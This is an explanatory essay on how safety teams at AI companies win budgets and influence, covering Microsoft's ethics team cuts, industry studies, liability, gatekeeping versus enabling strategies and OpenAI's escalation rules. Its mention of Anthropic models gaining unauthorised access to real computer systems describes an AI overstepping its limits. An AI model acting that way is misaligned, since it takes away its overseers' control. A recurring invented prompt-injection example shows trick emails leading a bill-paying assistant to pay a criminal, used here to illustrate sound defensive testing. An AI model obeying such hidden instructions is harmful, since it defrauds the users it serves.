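In a typical budget round, the head of each unit asks for staff and money, finance staff compare the requests with expected revenue, and executives trim them until the total fits. A product manager can promise that with ten more engineers, a feature will launch in March and earn $30 million by December, so executives who refuse have to lower the sales forecast. The head of a safety team can usually point only to losses that the team will prevent. Refusing her request leaves the forecast unchanged, because those losses were never included in it.

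Suppose a company must close one of two teams, each costing $10 million a year. The product team earns $15 million a year. The safety team lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%, which is worth $20 million a year on average. Closing the product team would cost the company a net $5 million, and closing the safety team would cost it a net $10 million. But even without the safety team, the company has a 97% chance of avoiding an accident that year, in which case its accounts will show a $10 million saving. The product manager can also support the $15 million figure with last year's sales, while the safety team's 2-percentage-point reduction is only an estimate. A sceptical executive who halves that estimate will value the team's work at $10 million, the same as its budget, and conclude that the company would lose nothing by closing it.

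Safety teams are even more tempting to cut because layoffs lower spending within months, while any resulting accident may come years later, when other executives are in charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI companies, argues that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

A company can move safety staff into its product teams, so that a unit with revenue pays their salaries. That may protect their jobs, but their new managers are responsible for launches. Microsoft did this with most of one team in 2022.

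### Microsoft's ethics and society team

One of Microsoft's responsible AI teams helped designers apply the company's AI principles to its products. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023 during layoffs of 10,000 employees, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

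Platformer obtained audio of a meeting after the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the team's concern about harm to society. He declined, but said the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. About five months later, the remaining members learned on a call with him that their jobs would be cut too.

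The salaries were small compared with what Microsoft hoped to earn. It had told investors that each percentage point of search market share taken from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. If we assume, for illustration, that the original 30 employees cost $400,000 each, the whole team cost $12 million a year, about two days of that revenue. But if the team's objections delayed a one-point gain by a week, Microsoft would lose about $38 million, three times the team's annual salaries. Montgomery attributed the October cut to the need for speed, which suggests that executives were more worried about delay than about salaries.

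The team had already tried arguing that its work would prevent losses. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text. Testers had found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. In the memo, the team warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the concerns in the memo. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

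After the layoffs, Microsoft still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, and Platformer counted three groups working on AI's risks. The company said it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its principles over six years, both in that office and across product teams. A former member of the eliminated team said product staff often read the office's principles and didn't know how to apply them. Headcount alone doesn't show whether the new arrangement worked, because someone on a product team may spend only a tenth of their time on responsible AI.

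Microsoft tied executives' pay to security in 2024 because of criticism from the US government, one of its customers. Artists whose styles an image tool copies have much less influence over the company.

### What 161 studies found

People at many other companies make similar complaints. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. The researchers started with 45 papers they knew, searched research databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of them recorded each paper's methods and findings, and the whole group then identified common themes. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, and only two papers reported controlled experiments.

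More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI (RAI) lower priority than other AI development. Staff say that RAI teams are too small and that companies assign engineers to core model work first. RAI staff often have to test for bias or privacy problems within a product team's schedule and budget, and some had time only for surface-level checks. Leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups find it especially hard to prioritize RAI. Recent studies report some improvement, including more dedicated RAI jobs and, at some companies, performance targets for documenting how models behave.

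The three-quarters figure is a share of papers, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is among companies. Many of the studies recruited people who do RAI work, and employees in most departments think their own deserves more money. Still, researchers have heard the same complaint in different industries since 2019, so it probably reflects more than a few disappointed teams. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and their employer might have preferred a more favorable conclusion. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants, and the reviewers call for research inside frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The finding may therefore apply less well to companies where some founders and many researchers are themselves worried about AI.

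Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that staff use to win support:

- Better tools can make RAI work quicker and cheaper.
- It protects the company's reputation and long-term profits.
- Customers are asking for it.
- Existing or expected laws require it.

Customer demand is particularly useful in a budget meeting because work that customers want can bring in revenue. In two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers had visibly asked for it. A legal requirement makes the work a cost of staying in business, and companies sometimes expand their RAI staff before a law takes effect. It is harder to win support by arguing that the work protects the company's reputation, because that argument depends on losses that may never happen.

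The reviewers also found repeated warnings that arguments based on profit lead to surface compliance. Some companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations and did not address the underlying harms. For example, a team might get its budget by promising a bias report that a bank has requested. Once the bank accepts the report, the team has delivered what it promised, even if it hasn't fixed the bias. To get more money to fix it, the team would have to show that the bank will check whether the bias is gone.

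### Does safety sell?

A bank suffers if its client chatbot leaks an account number or invents a fee, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. An AI company that sells to banks therefore has a reason to fund the safety work that reduces them. Anthropic has built much of its public image on this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says that because the company sells to businesses, it is not tempted to make an addictive product for advertisers.

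The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and most of the evidence is still indirect. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce's customers, particularly in finance and health care, pressed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Anthropic's model more secure. His source is a Salesforce executive, who is outside Anthropic but works for one of its partners. Kahn also cites a survey, published by an investor in Anthropic, that gave Anthropic about a third of the business market and OpenAI 25%. OpenAI disputes the survey's reliability.

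Spending records are better evidence of Anthropic's popularity. Ramp, which handles corporate card and invoice payments, tracks what share of its business customers pay each AI company. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI in April 2026, the first time Anthropic had led. A later update, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, reports 42.4% for Anthropic and 39.5% for OpenAI.

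But these figures don't show that customers chose Anthropic for safety. Kahn attributes the company's success largely to better performance on tasks that businesses care about, especially coding. The design company Figma, for example, chose Anthropic's model for a new product because it wrote code well. When Anthropic took the lead in April, Ramp's economist discussed price, outages and the ease of switching, but didn't mention safety. He also thought Anthropic's model had recently become worse. A better test would be whether customers left after Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

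Anthropic's sales staff often mean reliability when they talk about safety. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers want to know, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Reliability matters a great deal to honest customers, but a model that follows instructions perfectly would also follow a fraudster's, so the company needs other work to protect the fraudster's victims.

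Buyers will also pay to protect themselves from data leaks. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. Their average bid was close to the theoretically best amount. Companies can rarely offer such a guarantee, and customers may pay much less for a promise to try hard to prevent leaks.

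Falling prices could make safety work harder to fund from sales. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the effective price of a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) at $0.68, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026. Customers who can get similar answers for less may not want to pay for safety tests whose benefits they never notice.

Advertising safety may even put some customers off. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Anthropic's warnings reassure business buyers but remind everyone else that AI is dangerous. Airlines learned to keep the word "safe" out of their advertisements for the same reason. Amodei blames public distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough benefits, and the polls Gioino cites can't show which of them is right. Regulators still require airlines to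 maintain their planes, whether or not the airlines advertise it.

*Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted in February 2026, the month Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training, that the company struggled to balance safety with profits. His admission suggests that some safety measures do not win customers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, and that its policies had always paid too little attention to the harms of existing models.

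### When others bear the loss

Suppose a two-week delay would cost a company $100 million and cut the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1% (the figures are invented). If the incident would cost the company $5 billion, the delay saves the company an average of 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million. Executives who consider only the company's money will reject the delay. If the incident would also cost other people $20 billion, the average total saving is 0.01 × $25 billion = $250 million, and the delay is worth two and a half times its cost.

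The safety and finance staff could agree on every number in this example and still disagree about the launch. If the head of safety argues only from the company's losses, she will lose the argument, and on those terms she should. To win, she needs either executives who care about the other $20 billion in losses or a law that makes the company pay part of it.

Companies get paid for safety work when the person at risk is a customer who knows about the danger and can buy elsewhere. Examples include preventing data leaks, invented figures in financial reports, and coding agents from deleting a client's files. Customers have less reason to pay for preventing sexual deepfakes, whose victims may never have used the product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives such images as an example of market failure, because the harm falls on the victims and not the developer. Emotional dependence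 harms customers but also keeps them paying. Research on controlling much stronger models could protect everyone, including people who buy from a competitor, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it.

Companies' reports to investors follow a similar pattern. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved disclosed before and after each one. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

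Two incidents in November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the gap. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned of in its filings. Changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet didn't mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models to classify the incidents and filings, and a human coder agreed closely with the results on samples of each. Their matching was also generous, since a general sentence about a type of risk could count as disclosure. But a company can spend money on a harm it doesn't disclose, so the filings are only indirect evidence about budgets. Share prices provide similar evidence, which is also indirect. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found evidence that investors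 account for AI risk in some areas but not in others.

### The model maker's share of the benefit

A company that makes its model safer may collect only part of the benefit to its customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. The businesses pay for these accidents, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer model, but they bargain over how much. If the provider gets half of a $10 million saving, it won't spend $6 million to produce it.

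Competition pushes the travel agencies the other way. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. Tsoy's model covers routine errors but not catastrophes.

In the model, accident costs fall as a company trains on more safety data, according to a formula of this kind:

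accident costs = L / n^β

Here n is the amount of data, L sets the scale of the losses, and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is 0.5, a company needs four times as much data to halve its accidents. Now apply the formula to a single company that pays a fixed price for each piece of data. It should keep buying until one more piece costs as much as it saves, which gives:

n = (βL / price)^(1 / (1 + β))

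In the delay example, the company bears $5 billion of a $25 billion loss, or one-fifth. If it counts only a fifth of L, it will buy about a third as much data as it would if it counted all of L (0.2^(2/3) ≈ 0.34), and accidents will be about 1.7 times as common. The company can still truthfully describe its safety spending as substantial while leaving many worthwhile precautions undone.

### How liability and fines change the budget

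Liability can make the two-week delay worthwhile to the company. The table shows what happens if the company expects to pay different shares of the outsiders' $20 billion.

| Share of outsiders' losses the company expects to pay | Average saving to the company from the delay | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 million | Launch |
| 10% | $70 million | Launch |
| 25% | $100 million | Equal |
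| 50% | $150 million | Delay |
| 100% | $250 million | Delay |

Paying for a quarter of the harm is enough to make the two choices equal for the company, but it may expect to pay less. Victims may not know which company's model harmed them, may be unable to afford a lawsuit, or may each have lost too little to sue. Large payments have mostly gone to people who could identify the harm and had strong legal backing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used from pirated libraries, and Kahn writes that losing in court might have bankrupted it. Meta's child-safety settlement, which could be larger, was with state attorneys general.

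Liability also works poorly when the damage exceeds what the company owns. If the company in the example has only $8 billion, it can't lose more than that, however much a court awards. The delay then saves it at most 0.01 × $8 billion = $80 million, so launching is still cheaper. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a case for requiring frontier AI companies to insure against catastrophic risks, partly because insurers would then demand minimum precautions. An insurer covering the outsiders' $20 billion would have to charge at least $400 million for a 2% risk and $200 million for a 1% risk. The head of safety could then put a $200 million discount for waiting in this year's budget. But the insurer would need to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and the company's own experts may disagree about that.

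A regulator can fine a company for skipping required tests even if no accident happens. In the example, the expected cost of skipping the tests would have to rise by more than $50 million for the company to gain by waiting. If the regulator catches half the companies that skip the tests, a fine of more than $100 million would be enough. In Tsoy's model, rules that set a minimum level of safety raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance". If the regulator checks only for a completed test report, the company can meet the rule with a poor test and without reducing the 2% risk.

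Legal risk can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Platformer notes that when responsible AI teams describe a danger in writing, the document can later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep AI companies from studying or publicising harms that could hurt sales or attract regulation. An executive who fears a damaging memo might therefore cut the team that would write it. Courts could reduce that temptation by treating a failure to run reasonable tests as negligence. A company without the memo would then be no safer in court than one that had it and acted on it.

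## Gatekeeping or enabling: two ways to gain influence

A safety team that has secured its budget still has to get product teams to act on its findings. It can try gatekeeping, seeking influence through the right to approve, delay or refuse a launch, or enabling, helping product teams ship by giving them tools, advice and ready-made safeguards. Banks face a similar choice about the staff who oversee their risks. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions" or "business partners".

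### The same launch under each strategy

Suppose a company plans a 1 June launch for an assistant that reads users' email and pays their bills. A criminal could hide instructions in an email and trick the assistant into sending him money. The safety team wants the assistant to check with the user before it pays anyone new. The product manager fears that the extra question will annoy users.

A gatekeeping team first sees the assistant in mid-May, when it is nearly finished. The team asks for two weeks of access and sends the assistant 1,000 emails with hidden instructions. The assistant pays the criminal 20 times, so the team refuses to approve the launch until engineers add the confirmation screen. A product manager who cooperates gets an approval that will help her defend the launch if something goes wrong.

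An enabling team joins the project in January, while designers are still sketching screens. It brings a confirmation screen it has already built and a set of trick emails that engineers can use to test the assistant every night. It also points out that most people will rarely see the confirmation screen, because users need to confirm each payee only once.

| | Gatekeeping team | Enabling team |
|---|---|---|
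| What it asks for | Two weeks with the finished assistant | A place in design meetings and a few days of an engineer's time |
| When it gets involved | Mid-May | January |
| What it can refuse | The launch | Only its own help |
| What it gives in return | An approval that executives trust | A confirmation screen and nightly tests |

Adding the confirmation screen takes a week in January but six weeks by mid-May, because by then engineers have built the payment system on the assumption that nobody has to confirm anything. The enabling team can therefore get the same protection with much less work. But if the product manager turns the screen down in January, the team can only try to persuade her again.

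### Ways around a gatekeeper

Suppose executives will accept a delay of up to three weeks to prevent this kind of fraud. They would back the gatekeepers in January, when the fix takes one week, and overrule them in May, when it takes six. A product manager who doesn't want the screen therefore gains by keeping the gatekeepers away until May. She may do this without planning to, since busy managers tend to put off meetings that can only bring them more work.

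People interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) commonly complained that product teams consulted ethics staff too late, often after training a model and shortly before launching it. The study drew on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and conferences. One interviewee, called Gabriel in the study, thought that very early involvement would remove most of the anger over delays. He asked why teams went to ethics review so late, and the incentive to wait may be part of the answer.

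A product team can also go around the review, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India, or treat the product as an experiment, as Google did with Bard. In the invented launch, the product manager could describe 1 June as a limited trial and promise a full review before the "real" launch in September.

Some managers don't see why they should consult a safety team. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never needed his company's fairness team. He said small teams couldn't keep auditing every product, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.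 Six acquaintances are too few to generalise from, but a team can't do much gatekeeping if product managers don't know it exists.

Executives can openly overrule a gatekeeper or decline to support one. A former engineer and ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would speak up for a team that was getting in the way of somebody's launch. The researchers also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

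Engineers and ethics staff often regard the product manager as the real gatekeeper, so it might help to win her over. But the product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders. The researchers think larger steps, such as delaying a launch, need the company's backing. The product manager in the example could agree with the safety team about the fraud and still feel unable to move the launch date. She also has a reason to play down her power, since that makes her less responsible for the result.

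Gatekeepers also depend on other employees to bring them problems. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would ignore an ethically compromising situation. If reporting a fault leads to a six-week delay, developers have another reason not to report it.

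### What enablers can get by helping

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely had the authority to demand changes, so most relied on persuasion. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs". One, Kate, almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out who had the most influence in a team before he presented his results to it. Others worked to make their testing tools as easy to use as possible.

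Enablers can also use a design team's existing habits. *Technology Development with an Agenda* draws on Shilton's two years as a participant observer in a computing laboratory, where she evaluated attempts to make engineers consider privacy and surveillance. These attempts came from outside social scientists, colleagues, clients, research subjects and institutional authorities. In *Finding Values Levers*, a 2013 talk, Shilton discussed how ordinary design practices can encourage engineers to think about ethics and act on it. Testing a product on oneself could be one such practice. If the engineers in the invented launch let the assistant pay their own bills for a month, some might ask for the confirmation screen before the safety team did.

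Shilton watched people design technology in a research laboratory, which shows more than asking them about it afterwards. But a laboratory probably doesn't face the same pressure as a company with a launch date. Her levers may also work better for product teams than for capabilities teams, because an engineer who trains a base model can't easily try out all the products that others will build on it.

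With ready-made tools, safety staff don't have to persuade every team in person. Deng and colleagues found that companies were increasingly adopting toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI, but that these often didn't suit particular products. For example, engineers can't use a general fairness test to find out whether trick emails would get their assistant to pay criminals. Someone has to write those emails, and the safety team needs to know the product well to do that.

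### Where goodwill runs out

An enabling team needs favours from the people it may have to criticise. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, told Ali and colleagues that she was supposed to ask engineers for help but that "you can't ping them too much". A team in that position will save its requests for the most important problems, so it may miss others.

Enablers also tend to help the teams that want help. The ethics staff worked closely with colleagues who cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on indifferent or frustrated teams. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but the teams they gave up on may well have had the riskier products. Even good relationships may not last. James, an intern at a large technology company, had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising.

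Kate's approach of offering a better product works only when making the product safer also makes it better. James worked at a company that depended on engagement, and his job was to measure whether it should add friction to its AI products to make them more responsible. He had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the friction out than by adding it. During his internship, he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong.

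Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, help explain which objections an enabler can win. They surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns from their software work and interviewed 21 of them. Some worried about a bug, others about a feature, a whole product or the company's reason for existing. The more a concern called the organisation's goals into question, the harder it was to resolve.

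For example, one engineer reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes. There had recently been several crane accidents, so the company welcomed the warning, investigated and found a data entry mistake. Another interviewee suggested making a virtual reality product usable by people with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it. An engineer at a payday lender thought the business itself was wrong. He saw no point in raising this, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

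The participants in *It's about power* volunteered because they had ethical concerns, so the study can't show how common each kind is. But the pattern fits the invented launch. An assistant that pays criminals has a bug, and the product manager wants it fixed too. The confirmation screen changes a feature, which is harder but still negotiable. If a safety researcher thinks no current model is reliable enough to handle people's money, an enabling team has nothing to build.

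Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes the same limit. Companies welcome advice on building a system better but not attempts to police its use. Reviewers usually apply ethical principles during development, long after someone senior has decided to build the system for a particular customer. Even an enabling team that joins in January may therefore be too late to influence the decision it cares about most.

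A safety team that succeeds at enabling launches can increase the total risk. Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* that good risk management adds value by letting firms take on riskier projects. Suppose a company launches 10 features a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident. A new safeguard halves that chance, so the company feels confident enough to launch 30. The expected number of accidents rises from 0.10 to 0.15 a year. The extra profits may make this worthwhile for the company, but not for the outsiders who bear the harm.

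### Who feels free to object

Some safety staff gradually stop objecting without anyone telling them to. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied three teams at two technology companies and one group of activists, 16 people in all. Each team played a card game about how AI products might go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players and asked how the game differed from their usual discussions.

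One woman had heard that she was too negative at work. She was now trying to be a "team player" by saving her objections for the subjects she felt most strongly about. Another participant discussed privacy with her whole team but raised job losses from AI with only some of them. People often called a subject out of "scope", which let them avoid it without having to say the concern was wrong.

Rank and background also affected how freely people spoke. One participant without engineering training said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was the one mistaken. Several people spoke more freely when no manager was present. But a team that played with its manager reported no difficulty speaking up, so a manager can apparently earn enough trust for people to disagree openly.

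The game made it easier to speak because the answers had no consequences, but for the same reason Widder and colleagues doubted that it would change any products. Checklists may help more. Earlier research they cite found that employees feared being labelled troublemakers, and that a checklist could give them a legitimate reason to raise a problem. However, colleagues may treat anything missing from the list as out of scope.

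People who object without a formal procedure to support them also take a personal risk. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for more caution was risky because "it was not built into the process". Dave left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He expected to have to be the one to tell teams to stop a launch, and he thought he would have no protection if he did. Interviewees from marginalised backgrounds often felt these pressures more strongly. Some felt obliged to speak up because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

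The people who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated. But Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed people with worse experiences.

Most of these interviewees worked on ethics or fairness. Safety researchers at frontier labs are often accomplished engineers, so colleagues may have fewer doubts about their technical judgement. Calvin French-Owen's account of OpenAI in 2025 says that good ideas counted for more than office politics, which suggests that technical credibility would help them. But it doesn't settle disputes over resources. The Superalignment team couldn't get the chips it wanted, even with a chief scientist as its sponsor.

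### Choosing which launches to oppose

Holding back some objections can make the others more persuasive. Suppose 10% of launches have a serious fault. One safety team objects to 40% of launches and catches 95% of the faulty ones, so its objections are right about 24% of the time (0.095 / 0.40). A more selective team objects to 12% of launches and catches 80% of the faulty ones, so its objections are right about 67% of the time (0.08 / 0.12).

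Executives who notice the difference might act on 30% of the first team's objections and 90% of the selective team's. If they pick which objections to act on at random, the first team stops about 29% of faulty launches and the selective team stops 72%, even though it objects to fewer of them. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how strongly executives react to false alarms. It also assumes that the selective team drops its weakest objections.

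A team may drop the objections most likely to cause a quarrel. The woman who saved her disagreements for the subjects she felt strongly about wasn't necessarily raising the most dangerous problems. Written forecasts, which could also inform performance reviews, would help a team notice when it was dropping the wrong objections, if they covered the concerns it decided not to fight over.

### Two tests from banking

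Banks had risk managers long before AI companies had safety teams, and some of the complaints about the two groups are similar. According to *Risk managers gain new prominence in post-Lehman boardrooms*, senior bankers before the 2008 financial crisis often saw risk managers as a hindrance and a cost centre that policed the people bringing in the money.

Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo spent five years studying risk managers at two British banks. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) examines how these experts compete for decision makers' attention, partly through personal connections and partly through "toolmaking", which means adopting, using and reshaping the tools through which a bank understands its risks. Hall, Mikes and Millo argue that earlier research paid too much attention to formal structures and personal connections, and too little to tools.

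*How experts gain influence*, an article for managers by Mikes, Hall and Millo, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two groups of risk managers formally had the same influence. In practice, Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialities. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four skills the researchers identified (trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation), but Anglo's were strong in only some.

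This supports the enabling strategy, because risk managers with the same formal position had very different influence. But the study covered only two banks, and some other difference between them could explain the result. It also measured influence rather than safety. Influential risk managers might prevent large losses, or they might have become influential by telling executives what they wanted to hear.

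Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies (firms that own banks) on the strength and independence of their risk management. Firms with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better share returns and less "tail risk", or exposure to rare but very large losses, during it. Between 1995 and 2010, higher scores also tended to be followed by lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets.

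For their 2010 working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed firms. A firm with strong risk controls might simply be smaller or better run, so they adjusted for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives. They also adjusted for lasting differences between firms, to test whether a firm's own risk fell when its score rose. The result held even after they tried to correct for the possibility that a firm's risk affects its controls. But a board that becomes more cautious might strengthen risk management and make safer loans at the same time, which is hard to rule out completely.

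Gatekeepers can cite this study, since it links lower risk to a strong, independent risk function. However, the index measures how a firm organises risk management, not how its risk managers behave from day to day. Some high-scoring firms may have had independent risk managers who also built useful tools. The two studies are compatible if independence lets risk managers object and good tools get people to listen.

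The competition for attention probably carries over to AI companies. In both industries, specialists have to interrupt colleagues who bring in revenue and explain technical results to executives with little time. The effect on losses is much less certain to carry over. A bad loan costs the bank that made it, whereas many harms from AI fall on people outside the company. Regulators also require banks to manage risk across the whole firm, which gives a risk manager's objection some legal weight.

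Banks can also measure their risks better than AI companies can. They have long records of loan defaults, and their share prices move every day. A safety team that warns about a model escaping human control has no comparable record. A tool for estimating that risk could make the team influential even if its estimates were wrong, and executives might not find out for years.

### When each strategy works, and how to combine them

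Enabling works best when the safe version is also a better product and a technical change will fix the problem. It also suits the hundreds of small decisions that no review could cover. The team has to know the product well and stay in touch with its engineers over time. If the right answer is to drop a feature, an enabling team needs somebody else who can say so.

Gatekeeping is worth the friction when a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse. It works only if the product team cannot easily bypass the review and a senior executive is willing to support a refusal that costs money. At a workshop on their findings, Rakova and colleagues gathered recommendations, including one to let people at several levels of a company veto a product. Such a veto might stop a problem before it reached the executives with the most to lose from a delay, but it would also create more places where a project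 could get stuck.

Even vague outside rules can make a gatekeeper stronger. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy that found ambiguous demands made companies rely on their privacy professionals' judgement, which gave those professionals more power. An AI law that requires "reasonable" safety tests might do the same for safety staff, because somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. But if the penalty is small, executives may turn to whoever gives the least demanding answer.

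A company can combine gatekeeping and enabling by offering a shorter review to teams that use ready-made safeguards. Suppose it launches 200 features a year and has five reviewers who each work 220 days, or 1,100 days in total. If every review takes 10 days, they can review only 110 launches. If 150 of the launches use the safeguards and need only a one-day check, the reviewers spend 150 days on those and 500 on the other 50. They can then review every launch and have 450 days left, which they could use to improve the safeguards.

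This answers the director who said that small teams couldn't audit every product. It also gives product managers a selfish reason to use the confirmation screen. But a product with a new and risky purpose could pass the one-day check because it contains the right parts. Only a small minority of the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues described a procedure that could catch such cases. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and committee approval for any "sensitive use". Most of the interviewees who described such a procedure liked it.

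Safety staff can also agree with product staff on the consequences of a test before anyone runs it. OpenAI's preparedness team did this in 2024 with its fallback plan for GPT-4o. In the invented launch, the safety team could help design the assistant in January and get the product manager to sign a rule that it will launch on 1 June without the ability to make payments if it pays the criminal more than once in 1,000 trick emails. She doesn't yet know whether the assistant will pass, so she has less reason to bargain over the limit.

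Safety staff who have helped build a product for five months may find it hard to judge it fairly. They will have friends on the team, and a bad result will reflect on their own safeguards. A company could ask colleagues from another project to run the final test, while those who helped with the design explain how the product works. The testers would know the product less well, but they wouldn't rely on its engineers for favours.

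## How disputes are escalated and settled inside the company

Safety and product staff can agree on a test in advance and still disagree about the result. Suppose an AI assistant that pays bills sends money to the criminal in response to 4 of 1,000 trick emails, when the agreed limit was one. The product manager says that three of the four emails were so odd that no real criminal would write them. The safety lead expects criminals to try odder ones. If neither gives way, either can escalate the disagreement to someone with more authority.

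### From the two leads to the board

The leads of the two teams know a dispute best because they have read the emails about it, and they can settle it in an afternoon. But neither can give the other orders, so a settlement lasts only as long as both accept it. The next step is usually a review body, an internal committee that examines a model or feature and approves it or advises on its release. Its members will probably read a report rather than the emails, and the chief executive above them may read a one-page summary of that report. The board knows mainly what executives choose to tell it, unless it asks for more.

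People with more authority tend to know less about a case, so whoever writes their summary has a lot of influence. That is why it matters whether Jen Gennai softened the reviewers' document on Bard before Google's senior leaders received it.

Appeals also take time. Suppose the leads argue for two days, the committee needs five days to read the report and meet, and the chief executive takes two more to decide. An objection raised nine days before the launch would be resolved just in time. If the launch were six days away, the product would be released before the committee finished, unless somebody suspended the launch during the appeal. A board that meets four times a year will rarely meet in time to help unless its chair calls a special meeting.

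Reporting lines determine who hears a dispute first. If the safety lead and the product or capabilities lead report to the same vice president, the dispute may end there. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disagreement about reporting lines at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains and that its leads report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If so, their warnings first reach a manager whose job is safety.

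### Advice and decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff compile a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, a Safeguards Report on how the company will limit the risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads the reports. It can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest others. In the framework, OpenAI tells the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

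The group only makes recommendations on launches. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who keeps recommending delays, though one-year terms also make it easy to bring in new people.

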